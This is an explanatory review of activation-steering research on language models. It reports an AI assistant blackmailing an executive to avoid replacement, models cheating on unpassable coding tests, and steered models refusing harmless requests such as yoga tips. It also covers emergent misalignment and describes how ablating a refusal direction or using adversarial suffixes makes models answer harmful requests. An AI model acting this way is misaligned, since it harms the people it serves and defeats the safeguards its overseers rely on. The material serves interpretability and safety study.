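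Several recent methods steer by turning the activation while keeping its length fixed, but Aparin and Gaintseva found that this works poorly when the turn is large. They turned activations to a fixed, steep angle toward the concept and varied only the length. Making the activations 20% longer than the originals reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by a factor of about 1.8, while scores on the steered behavior changed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. Ordinary addition, which also lengthens activations, did less damage at the same angle than turning them at a fixed length.

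The researchers conjecture that a fixed length leaves too little room for everything else the activation has to represent. This can't be the whole explanation, because each later layer rescales the activation before processing it. Length may matter more when those layers add their output to the activation, since the same addition changes a longer activation's direction less. Aparin and Gaintseva steered only one layer in each model, three-quarters of the way through, so the best length could differ at other layers.

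### How the effect spreads through the model

A vector added in one layer can influence the answer only through the computations of later layers. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced this process for refusal in three small models with 2, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They steered the models both to refuse harmless requests and to answer harmful ones.

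They treated each model as a network of connections, each running from the output of one component to the input of a later one. The smallest model had 8,790 connections after the steered layer, and the largest had 195,865. For each connection, the researchers estimated how much the model's preference for the steered next word would change if only that connection carried its steered value. They did this at every position in each answer where steering changed the model's choice of word. Then they ranked the connections and looked for a small set, or circuit, that could produce the effect on its own.

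Between 8% and 11% of the connections recovered 85% of the effect, while the rest together recovered almost none. Most of the vector's effect on refusal therefore passes through a small part of the network, even though the vector enters the residual stream, where every later component can read it.

The researchers then compared three refusal vectors in each of the two smaller models: a difference-in-means vector and two vectors trained on example answers. The vectors pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42 (1 means identical directions and 0 means right angles). Yet their circuits shared about 90% of their connections, and the circuit found for one vector also worked for the others. Random circuits of twice the size recovered less than 10% of the effect.

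A similarity of 0.10 is well above chance, because two random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02 in magnitude. Cheng and colleagues also found that they could set 85–96% of a vector's entries to zero and keep most of its effect, and that the entries that mattered overlapped between vectors far more than chance would predict. Low similarity between two vectors is therefore weak evidence that they work by different mechanisms.

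### Where attention looks and what it copies

Attention computes a score for each earlier token and copies information from those tokens in proportion to their scores. A steering vector could change the scores, so that attention copies from different tokens, or it could change the information copied from the same tokens.

Cheng and colleagues separated these possibilities by freezing one part at a time. At each step, they ran the model without steering and stored its attention scores, then ran it again with steering but used the stored scores. Freezing the scores reduced the effect on refusal by only 8.83% on average, while freezing the copied information instead reduced it by 64%. Hiding the vector from the feed-forward networks reduced the effect by 45%, so steering also acts through them.

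Refusal steering thus depends mostly on what attention copies from tokens, and hardly at all on which tokens it gives the most weight. This makes sense if the vector is present at every token, because attention will then copy it regardless of how the weight is distributed. A written instruction, by contrast, occupies only a few tokens, so it can influence the answer only if attention gives those tokens enough weight.

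The researchers partly translated what attention copied by checking which words the vector's contribution through each attention head makes more likely. Attention heads are the units that compute attention in parallel. Some heads promoted words such as "forbidding", "prohibition" and "never". The method worked even for a vector that gave only unrelated fragments when translated directly.

These experiments cover one concept, refusal, and one steered layer per model, and they include no large models. Refusal may also be unusual because developers deliberately train models to give a strong and uniform response. A concept such as fear of marriage might be spread across many more connections.

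### Languages, code and combined concepts

In *Aggregate and conquer*, an early version of the *Science* study, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) added vectors to change the language of a model's answers, for example to make it answer an English question in Mandarin. They also steered models to translate sentences into Mandarin, German and Spanish, and all five methods of finding vectors did about equally well.

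Telling English from Chinese is trivial because the characters differ, and there is no obvious reason why steering with a direction that separates them should turn a sentence in one into its translation in the other. Beaglehole and colleagues call the link between detecting and steering a fundamental open question.

They also found that concept vectors transfer between human languages. Scherbakov and colleagues have related evidence from detection. They generated stories in five languages, computed each vector from four of them, and used it to classify stories in the fifth. The vectors separated the concept from its opposite almost perfectly, but the test was fairly easy because the stories were artificial and often had the same plots. In *Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering* (2025), a trained vector transferred less well between languages that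 the model represents more differently.

In a harder test of the vectors, the team asked models to restate a Python program and steered them toward JavaScript. GPT-4o gave higher ratings to translations made with Recursive Feature Machines (RFMs) than to those made with difference-in-means, and principal component analysis produced no valid translations. The researchers also ran 15 of the top-rated programs. Fourteen worked and passed at least five tests, and the last one worked after they deleted an extra curly brace. UC San Diego reports that steering also improved translation from Python to C++ in the published study.

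To combine concepts, the team added a weighted sum of their vectors in every layer. This could make a model dishonest in Shakespearean English, for example. The effects are most likely to stay separate if the vectors are at right angles, because adding one then leaves the component along the other unchanged. Earlier attempts to combine vectors in the same layer had failed. The team's early evidence was sample answers rather than success rates, so it shows that some combinations work but not how often they do.

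Changing the coefficient can also shift a model's output gradually. In one experiment, researchers trained an RFM on product reviews with ratings from 1 to 5, then steered models as they reviewed 100 average items. As the coefficient rose, the ratings moved from very negative through moderate to very positive.

The team observed that newer and larger models are easier to steer, but a larger model may respond strongly to a vector at first and still recover from it. In AE Studio's *Endogenous Steering Resistance*, researchers used sparse autoencoder (SAE) features to push Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models toward unrelated topics. Sometimes a model began an off-topic answer, wrote that it had made a mistake and then gave a more relevant answer while the steering continued. Larger models did this more often, but the sample was small and the researchers call the trend preliminary.

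### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

Many demonstrations of steering compare a steered model only with an unsteered one, but an operator who wants a formal answer could also ask the model for one. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting on 500 concepts, using the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. The concepts came from descriptions of SAE features. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction for each concept, and the researchers placed it before the user's request.

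Another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for expressing the concept, for following the request and for fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a low score reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single zero makes the final score zero. Wu and colleagues chose each method's coefficient on half of the requests and tested it on the other half.

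They also tested detection, meaning how well a method recognizes a concept in a text. The detection score is the chance that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. These are the averages for the main methods:

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.615 | not tested |
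| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, trains small additions to the weights. LoReFT trains a small adjustment to the activations instead, and Wu and colleagues count it as fine-tuning. Their method, ReFT-r1, trains a single vector to detect and produce a concept.

Prompting was clearly the best way to get a concept into an answer, followed by fine-tuning. Its lead grew with model size. Prompting's score rose from about 0.7 on the smaller Gemma to 1.07 on the larger one, while the score for difference-in-means hardly changed. Fine-tuning used only 72 example answers per concept and might do better with more. The simple vectors were slightly better than prompting at detecting concepts. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but one of the worst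 for steering.

Difference-in-means scored low in Wu and colleagues' test, while Davarmanesh and colleagues report success rates of over 70% for the same method. The results are not directly comparable, because Davarmanesh and colleagues steered nearly every layer and counted the best of several coefficients, whereas Wu and colleagues steered one layer and had to choose the coefficient beforehand.

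Later results were more favorable to steering. Scherbakov and colleagues used difference-in-means vectors and reached average scores of 1.18 to 1.27 on a similar 0-to-2 scale, including 1.18 on the same 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. These scores don't show that their vectors would beat prompting in *AxBench*, because their task was easier. They asked questions related to each pair of opposites, such as whether people can improve their economic circumstances, and steered the answers toward hardiness or helplessness. In *AxBench*, a method might have to make the model mention the Golden Gate Bridge when answering an unrelated question.

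In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argued that *AxBench* was an unfair test of SAEs. When they used labeled examples to choose and name the features, SAEs came close to LoRA's score, so the original result was partly due to a failure to find the right features. Cheng and colleagues also cite newer vectors, trained directly on example answers, that compete with prompting and fine-tuning. These results narrow the gap, but much of the improvement comes from training and labels, and steering was appealing partly because it needed little of either.

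Steering has its clearest advantage when the prompt conflicts with the desired behavior, a case *AxBench* doesn't test. In *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026) steered three open models toward particular programming languages and libraries. The vectors worked well with neutral prompts and often still had an effect when the prompt asked for the opposite choice. In one example, Beaglehole and colleagues asked a model about Cam Newton, the American football player, while steering it toward Isaac Newton. The model described Cam Newton as an English mathematician who lived from 1646 to 1727.

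When an operator controls the prompt and wants an ordinary change of topic or style, prompting usually works best. Fine-tuning is more practical for a lasting change, since the model then needs no intervention while it runs. Steering makes more sense for adjusting a behavior by degrees, or for overriding a user's prompt or the model's own training.

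## Directions for personas and character traits

The 512-concept study included personas such as Ada Lovelace. Researchers can also compute directions for character traits, such as malice or sycophancy, which matter to developers because they can affect any conversation. In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced a largely automatic procedure for finding these directions, which they called persona vectors. Other teams have since used the procedure to steer models, check training data and keep training from changing a model's character.

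### From a description to a vector

The procedure needs only a description of the trait in plain language, which people or a language model use to write contrasting instructions. For malice, *Steering at the Source* (2026) paired an instruction to prioritize cruelty with one to prioritize kindness and helpfulness. Under each instruction, the model then answers the same questions, such as what to do with a neighbor's lost wallet full of cash.

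A model given such instructions may still write something incoherent or refuse to play a malicious character. A second model therefore scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and researchers discard the answers that score too low on either. They then compute a difference-in-means vector from the remaining answers, using activations averaged over all the tokens of each answer instead of activations from the prompt.

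Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, used 20 questions and five wordings of each instruction, which gave 100 answers per persona. They applied the procedure to saved copies of the open model OLMo-3-7B from different points in its pretraining. Models at that stage don't reliably follow instructions, so the team described a character called Alex and had the model continue the text. They could extract working vectors after only about 0.22% of pretraining, and these vectors also steered the finished chat model. The timing varied by trait. The malice vector reached nearly its full effect early, while the humor vector barely worked by the end of pretraining. The team found a similar pattern in Apertus-8B.

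In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tested how far steering could change 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They called a trait "natural" if it scored at least 70 out of 100 without steering and steering raised it by no more than 10 points, and "steerable" if it started below 70 and steering raised it by at least 10. In Qwen, 28 traits were steerable, 24 were natural and one was neither. All nine traits related to working as an agent, such as being resourceful, were natural in both models. This result is partly a ceiling effect, since a trait that already scores 95 can rise by only 5 points. Steering worked best on exaggerated or undesirable styles, including hyperbole in both models.

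Zeng and colleagues also steered Qwen toward two traits at once, for all 171 pairs of 19 general traits. Both traits appeared in 64 pairs, one dominated in 67, and both became much weaker in 40. Those 40 pairs all consisted of two steerable traits. Combining vectors is therefore less dependable than selected examples suggest, at least when both are applied at full strength in the same layer.

### Predicting and preventing changes during training

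Fine-tuning on flawed data can change a model's character, and persona vectors can be used to check the data first. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a measure called projection difference, which is how far a training example's activations differ from the base model's along a persona vector. An example with a large difference toward sycophancy is likely to make the model more sycophantic, even if a text-only filter would accept it.

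*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) ran a similar check, using vectors for eight traits, on two sets of training texts that taught a model the same false facts in different ways. Only sycophancy separated the two sets for all seven facts, by 0.24 to 0.56 standard deviations, and even this difference was hard to interpret as a sign of the misalignment the paper was studying. The check also can't detect a trait that wasn't included.

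Persona vectors can also help prevent fine-tuning from giving a model an unwanted trait. In preventative steering, developers add the vector for that trait during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. A small example shows why this can work. Suppose that an activation has a component of 1 along the vector for malice, and that a component of 4 would best fit the training data. Ordinary training would change the weights to raise the component to 4. If developers add 3 units of the vector, the component is already 4, so the weights don't need to change. If they add 5 units, the component is 6 and training pushes it down towards 4, which leaves the model less malicious than before once the vector is removed.

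Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in *Shifting the Gradient*. After fine-tuning on moderately malicious answers, the model scored 34.3 out of 100 for malice without preventative steering and 1.3 with it. After fine-tuning on extremely malicious answers, the scores were 91.7 and 33.3. A random vector of the same length had almost no protective effect, so the direction matters. As in the example with 5 units, the added vector reversed training's push along the malice direction. But when the researchers removed that part of the training signal, the protection weakened but did not disappear, so the reversal can't be the full explanation.

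Preventative steering also blocked things the model was supposed to learn. Grant and colleagues wrote all the malicious answers in capital letters, a harmless habit that an ideal defense would let through. After training, 99.4% of the model's text was in capitals without preventative steering, compared with 50.8% with it. Stronger steering blocked both the malice and the capitals almost completely.

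In other tests, the method removed much less of the trait. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on sycophantic or hallucinated answers, which raised the trait scores to 89–100%. With their strongest preventative steering, sycophancy scores were still 28–76% and hallucination scores 70–95%. General knowledge scores barely changed, but the models' refusal behavior did change. Each result comes from a single training run, so the exact figures are uncertain.

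### The assistant axis

The helpful assistant is a character that a model learns to play. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) studied where this character lies among others by asking three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters to play 275 roles, including consultants, pirates and ghosts. Each model gave 1,200 answers per role, and a judge removed those that didn't fit the role. The researchers then averaged the activations for each role and used principal component analysis to find the main way the roles differed.

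In all three models, the main component ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles such as evaluator and consultant. The default assistant was almost at the evaluator and consultant end of this component, but closer to the middle on the other leading components. The researchers then defined the assistant axis more directly, as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average over the roles. When they steered Qwen 3 32B away from the assistant while it was playing an economist, it stopped describing itself as a language model and wrote that it was born in São Paulo. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

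Lu and colleagues next had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to the assistant persona during coding and writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI consciousness. The researchers call this persona drift, although the shift was not necessarily gradual. The latest user message explained 53–77% of the variation in a model's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous answer. In one conversation, Qwen began by playing a broker of illegal financial information, returned to the assistant range after several ordinary how-to questions, and then refused a harmful request in half of the repeated runs.

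Models further from the assistant persona gave harmful answers more often, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Distance alone doesn't determine this, because the demon persona gave more harmful answers than the angel persona even though both are about equally far from the assistant.

To limit drift, the researchers used activation capping, which changes an activation only if its component along the axis falls below a threshold τ:

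capped activation = h + max(τ − h · v, 0) × v

If the threshold is 5, for example, a component of 3 becomes 5, while a component of 7 stays the same. This affects ordinary conversations less than adding a constant vector would, because many of their activations are already above the threshold.

In Qwen and Llama, capping reduced harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. These jailbreaks originally succeeded 65–89% of the time, so about 26–35% would still work after a reduction of that size. Lu and colleagues chose the best of many settings using these same tests, so the results might be somewhat worse on new ones. They also replayed several separate conversations with capping. In one, Qwen had encouraged a simulated user's delusions about awakening an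 AI, and the capped model gave more cautious answers.

Models may drift more during coding than these short conversations suggest. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 frontier models from ten organizations in long coding sessions and found substantial drift in some. A single reminder largely restored the assistant's usual manner. The study judged only the models' text, so it doesn't show whether their activations moved along the same axis.

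### Persona features and emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad answer sometimes makes it behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied this by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code or on incorrect advice in a single field, such as health or car maintenance. The model then sometimes expressed malice or recommended crimes when asked about unrelated subjects. When someone needed money quickly, a version trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

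To find out what had changed, the OpenAI team used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most after the bad training, steered with each one, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. Several others respond to sarcasm. Adding the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned versions.

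The researchers propose that GPT-4o learned many characters in pretraining, including malicious ones. Under this account, fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a malicious character because that helps the model predict the advice, and the character's other behavior then appears too. Experiments with reasoning models fit this account. When a grader rewarded wrong answers, the models sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

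The toxic persona feature also became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. This was a fairly easy test of early detection, because the team already knew what kind of misbehavior to look for.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering with a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and steering could also return misaligned models nearly to normal. The researchers searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracted the relevant set of directions before anyone had trained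 a misaligned version of the model, and compared it with random directions. This is better evidence that the character exists before the bad training, because the researchers didn't need a misaligned model to find it.

Wang and colleagues apparently undid the damage easily, reducing the misalignment score of a model trained on insecure code to 0.1% by fine-tuning it on 120 examples of secure code. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that some repairs only hide the problem. One is inoculation prompting, in which developers include an instruction to behave badly during training and remove it afterwards. GPT-4.1 models trained this way on insecure code looked better in standard tests, but became misaligned again under some harmless system prompts, including one to be direct and honest. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026),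 *Conditional misalignment* also found that fine-tuning on good data can leave misalignment that returns in certain contexts.

### Emotion concepts

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic looked for vectors for emotions, which are more temporary than character traits. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. They then averaged the activations for each emotion, subtracted the average over all emotions, and removed patterns that also varied in neutral text. The vectors responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. For instance, when a user reported taking a painkiller, the "terrified" vector became more active if the dose was dangerous, even though only a number in the prompt had changed.

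The researchers then steered the model in a fictional workplace, where it played an AI assistant that reads company emails and learns that it will soon be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector raised the rate to 72%, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it to zero. The team used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognized the test too often to blackmail anyone.

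They found a similar effect in programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. As steering went from suppressing to amplifying the "desperate" vector, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% to about 70%. In one example, the model steered toward desperation cheated without writing anything that sounded desperate. Adding the "loving" vector made the model more sycophantic, and subtracting it made the model harsher.

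Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns functional emotions and say the patterns don't imply subjective experience. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that even the functional comparison is only partly right. Emotions in people reorganize attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, and the paper finds no comparable reorganization in Claude.

*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) looked for emotion vectors in two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. In both, the main difference between the vectors correlated with how positive or negative people consider the emotions, at up to 0.76 and 0.83, so the arrangement isn't specific to Claude. However, this provides little evidence about blackmail or cheating, and Sofroniew and colleagues point out that simple word vectors might show a similar arrangement.

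### Does steering show that a model has a trait?

Any model that can write a convincing villain needs some way to represent malice, so finding a vector that steers a model toward malice doesn't show that the model is malicious. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted one from a model that had barely begun pretraining and had no assistant character yet. Better evidence that a model has a trait would be that the trait's vector is active in ordinary use, without steering, and affects the model's decisions as well as its tone.

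Some of the experiments come close to this. The toxic persona feature became more active in GPT-4o after bad training, without any steering, and suppressing it made the model behave better. In unsteered runs of the blackmail test, the "desperate" vector was more active on the prompt versions that led to more blackmail. Steering with it also changed what the model did, sometimes without any emotional language, so these vectors do more than change the model's style.

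A persona vector may change which of many characters the model portrays, which is a simpler explanation than a change in a lasting trait. The extraction procedure makes this likely, because researchers ask the model to act maliciously and average its activations while it does so. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) found that the persona vectors for malice and hallucination both overlapped with a feature for elaborate, dramatic prose. Steering with the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o sound like a comically evil character. The emotion vectors in Claude respond similarly to the assistant, the user and people in stories. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a lasting emotional state in the assistant and did not find one.

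Trait names can also make the vectors seem more specific than they are. In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), vectors for general roles, such as a skeptic or a judge, reduced sycophancy 68% as much as a vector made specifically for sycophancy in one model and 98% as much in another. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) found that examples of sycophancy fell into two groups and probes trained on one group worked poorly on the other. A single score for sycophancy may therefore combine several tendencies.

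The two explanations predict different behavior. A model with a lasting trait should show it in many contexts, while a model portraying a character may stop when the context changes. The evidence so far mostly fits the second explanation. A model's position on the assistant axis depends heavily on the latest message, and misalignment that seems to be gone can return with a different system prompt. This is not especially reassuring for safety, because the assistant is also a character the model portrays, and if the model has access to real email, a blackmail message does the same harm whether or not the model has a lasting tendency to send one.

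## How suppressing refusal from inside makes a model answer harmful requests

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so an experiment that switches refusal off also tests how deep that training goes. Early attempts to steer refusal had mixed results. In 2023, Panickssery and colleagues built a vector from multiple-choice questions that changed which option a model picked, but not whether it refused in longer answers. Panickssery also proposed looking for a single refusal direction, and later co-wrote *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which much of the current work builds on.

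### Removing the direction and adding it

Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful requests, such as one for a computer virus, and 128 harmless ones, such as one for two benefits of going to college. At many places in the model, they subtracted the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones, which gave one candidate direction per place. They used another 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests to choose one direction per model. Removing it had to stop refusal and have little effect on responses to harmless requests, and adding it had to cause refusal.

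They then removed the chosen direction while each model processed 100 new harmful requests, in categories such as fraud, malware and disinformation. The unmodified models refused nearly all of them. Without the direction, most of the models refused very few. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the share of answers containing a typical refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and the share that a safety classifier rated safe fell from 97% to 15%.

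In the opposite test, the researchers added the direction while the models processed 100 harmless requests, and the models began to refuse these too. When asked for three benefits of yoga, Google's Gemma 7B refused, saying that yoga could strain the body and was potentially harmful. It also refused to list some verbs in the present continuous, saying that this would be illegal and unethical.

Neither test would be enough alone. If removing a direction stops refusal, the direction may just be something refusal depends on, and adding more of it may not cause refusal. If adding a direction causes refusal but removing it changes nothing, the direction can trigger refusal, but the model normally refuses in some other way. A direction that passes both tests is much more likely to be what the model uses to refuse. Since the researchers selected directions for passing both tests, the evidence comes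 from these directions also working on requests that weren't used in the selection.

After ablation, Llama 3 8B could still write a refusal sentence when the researchers asked it to repeat one word for word, but it no longer wrote one in response to the harmful request itself. This suggests that ablation does more than stop the model from writing the words of a refusal.

Arditi and colleagues also found that a jailbreak using only text suppressed the refusal direction. An adversarial suffix is apparent gibberish that an algorithm has optimized so that adding it to the end of a harmful request makes a model comply. The team added one that worked on Qwen 1.8B, a small model from Alibaba, to 128 harmful requests. Without a suffix, the model's activations had a large component along the refusal direction. A random suffix of the same length made little difference, but the adversarial suffix reduced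 that component to near the level for harmless requests. The attention heads that normally contributed most to the refusal direction attended to the adversarial suffix instead of the request.

The suffix therefore seems to suppress refusal by drawing the model's attention away from the harmful words. Steering works differently. Cheng and colleagues found that its effect on refusal hardly depends on which words the model attends to. However, the suffix analysis covers only one small model and one suffix, because suffixes that worked across many prompts were hard to find.

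### What the models kept and lost

Someone with access to the weights can also make the removal permanent. The researchers gave these permanently altered models standard tests, including MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, and GSM8K, which has school-level arithmetic problems. Some of the scores before and after the change were:

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
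|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 61.8 → 59.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2 → 76.5 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 56.4 → 55.0 |
| Yi 34B | 74.9 → 73.5 | 65.0 → 65.5 | 55.4 → 51.9 |
| Yi 6B | 63.2 → 62.6 | 40.6 → 39.0 | 50.1 → 44.2 |
| Qwen 7B | 56.8 → 54.8 | 48.1 → 41.8 | 51.6 → 47.9 |

Scores on tests other than TruthfulQA fell by less than one percentage point on average, and most of the differences were too small to distinguish from noise. The main exceptions were Qwen 7B, which lost more than six points in arithmetic, and Yi 34B, which lost a little on MMLU and on a test of common-sense reasoning. On harmless requests, the altered Llama 3 8B often wrote exactly the same text as the original.

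TruthfulQA scores fell in all 13 models, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. The test includes questions about conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, where a good answer often has to reject the premise. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama 3 8B answered that there was no such lie and no conclusive evidence of alien ships. The altered version also said there was no definitive proof, but then suggested reasons why governments might hide the truth. Refusing a request and rejecting its premise may therefore depend on some of the same mechanisms. The two can't be identical, though, because the altered Llama 3 70B still corrected a user who asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat.

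The altered Llama 3 8B also described its own behavior inaccurately. When the researchers listed five requests and asked which ones it would accept, it answered, much as the original did, that it would reject the three harmful ones. But the reasons it gave made little sense. For instance, it said it would decline one because the request was a factual question that didn't call for a creative response. Asking a model what it would refuse is therefore a poor way to check whether its safeguards still work.

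### Amplifying anti-refusal

The 512-concept study in *Science* brought this kind of result to a much wider audience. According to MIT News, a model steered toward anti-refusal gave instructions for robbing a bank. UC San Diego reports that the researchers decreased the importance of refusal, and that a model then explained how to use cocaine. These descriptions sound like opposites, but they refer to the same kind of change. If r is the refusal direction, the anti-refusal direction is −r, and adding it with a coefficient α gives

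h + α(−r) = h − αr

If an activation has a component of 5 along the refusal direction, adding 3 units of the anti-refusal direction or subtracting 3 units of the refusal direction leaves a component of 2.

Davarmanesh and colleagues find the refusal vector the same way they find the fear-of-marriage vector, except that they instruct the model to refuse because the question is malicious. Steering with a negative coefficient then suppresses refusal (anti-refusal). Their prompts differ only in the instruction, whereas Arditi and colleagues had compared harmful requests with harmless ones. Both methods give a vector that can be used to suppress refusal, but the two vectors may not represent the same thing.

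Arditi and colleagues also compared subtracting the refusal vector with ablating it. Suppose that harmful requests have an average component of 5 along the refusal direction and harmless ones have a component of 1. Ablation sets both to 0. Subtracting the difference of 4 brings the harmful requests down to 1, where harmless ones normally are, but it also pushes the harmless ones to −3, a value the model may never have encountered. This makes the model worse at predicting text even when there is nothing to refuse. The researchers measured this on harmless answers that the original Llama 3 8B had written, and included a fine-tuned version for comparison:

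| Change to Llama 3 8B | Answers with a refusal phrase | Answers rated safe | Prediction error on its own harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 97% | 0.195 |
| Directional ablation | 1% | 15% | 0.213 |
| Subtracting the refusal vector | 1% | 16% | 0.441 |
| Fine-tuning | 0% | 8% | 0.273 |

Subtraction suppressed refusal about as well as ablation, but it more than doubled the prediction error, while ablation raised it by only 9%.

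The two universities describe individual answers from the *Science* study, which show that anti-refusal steering can work but not how often it does. Some of the answers contained personal data. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025), the preprint of the study, reports that ten Social Security numbers in a row passed a check by outside verification services, and that the email addresses and social media links were also valid. UC San Diego later said it was unclear whether the Social Security numbers were real or fabricated. A number can pass a validity check without belonging to the person the model names, so the check doesn't show that the model had memorized anyone's records.

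The team could not test closed commercial models such as Claude, but expects the method to work on any open model. Arditi and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold for proprietary models or much larger ones. Neither study shows that closed models would resist the same change if someone had their weights.

### How researchers score refusal and harm

All these results depend on how researchers decide whether a model has refused and whether an answer is harmful. Arditi and colleagues scored the two separately.

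The researchers measured refusal with a program that searched each answer for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI" and counted the answer as a refusal if any of them appeared anywhere in it. This method takes little compute and is easy to reproduce, but the rest of the answer doesn't affect the result. To measure harm, they used Llama Guard 2, an open model from Meta trained to recognize unsafe content. Given the request and the answer, it labels the answer safe or unsafe according to 11 categories, including violent crimes, privacy and hate.

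The two scores can differ. When the altered Llama 3 70B corrected the user about the flat Earth, its answer contained no refusal phrase but was harmless. The altered Gemma 7B answered a request for a bomb-making tutorial with ingredients closer to those of a bath bomb, and Llama Guard 2 rated the answer safe. Qwen 72B first declined a request about breaking into a laboratory but then offered a general outline. The phrase search counted this answer as a refusal, while Llama Guard 2 rated it unsafe.

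After ablation, only 1% of Llama 3 8B's answers contained a refusal phrase, but the classifier rated 15% safe. At least 14 of the 100 answers were therefore neither refusals nor harmful by these measures. The phrase search alone would have given a success rate of 99% instead of 85%. With this difference in mind, Cheng and colleagues used a phrase search to check whether steering made models refuse harmless requests, but used Llama Guard 2 as the stricter test of whether it made them answer harmful ones.

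There is also a shortcut that doesn't require the model to write an answer at all. Refusals by a given model tend to start with the same word, such as the "I" in "I cannot". The probability P that the model gives to such openings is therefore a rough estimate of how likely it is to refuse. Both teams convert this probability into log-odds:

refusal metric = log(P / (1 − P))

The metric is 0 when P is 50%, about 4.6 when P is 99% and about 6.9 when P is 99.9%, so it still changes measurably when refusal is nearly certain. It is useful for comparing many candidate vectors quickly. But a helpful answer can also begin with "I", and a model can open with an apology and then comply, so the researchers based their main results on full answers.

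The measured success rate also depends on the choice of requests and judge. In a separate comparison with other jailbreaks, Arditi and colleagues used 159 harmful requests and a different classifier. Six altered models from the Llama 2 and Qwen families had attack success rates between 61% and 80% without a system prompt, though the default system prompt lowered the rate sharply for Llama 2. With default system prompts and no jailbreak, the unaltered versions answered fewer than 10% of the same requests. Ablation has a large effect by either measure, but a model that scores 85% on one test isn't necessarily easier to alter than a model that scores 62% on the other.

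### What refusal training leaves in place

Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction using only requests, without answers to them. They then removed that direction from the model's activations, which added no new information. Whatever the altered model wrote about malware or fraud must therefore have come from the request and what the model had already learned. Refusal training had left that knowledge in place and controlled whether the model expressed it. The *Science* study similarly concluded that models know more than they express in their answers.

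Arditi and colleagues found further support in the pretrained versions of four models, which had not yet been trained to refuse. They measured how closely these models' activations aligned with the refusal directions of the finished chat models. The alignment was strong for harmful requests and weak for harmless ones, much as in the chat models, even though the pretrained models don't refuse harmful requests. Refusal training seems to have connected an existing distinction between harmful and harmless requests to a new behavior. The comparison shows only that the direction was present, because the researchers didn't steer the pretrained models with it.

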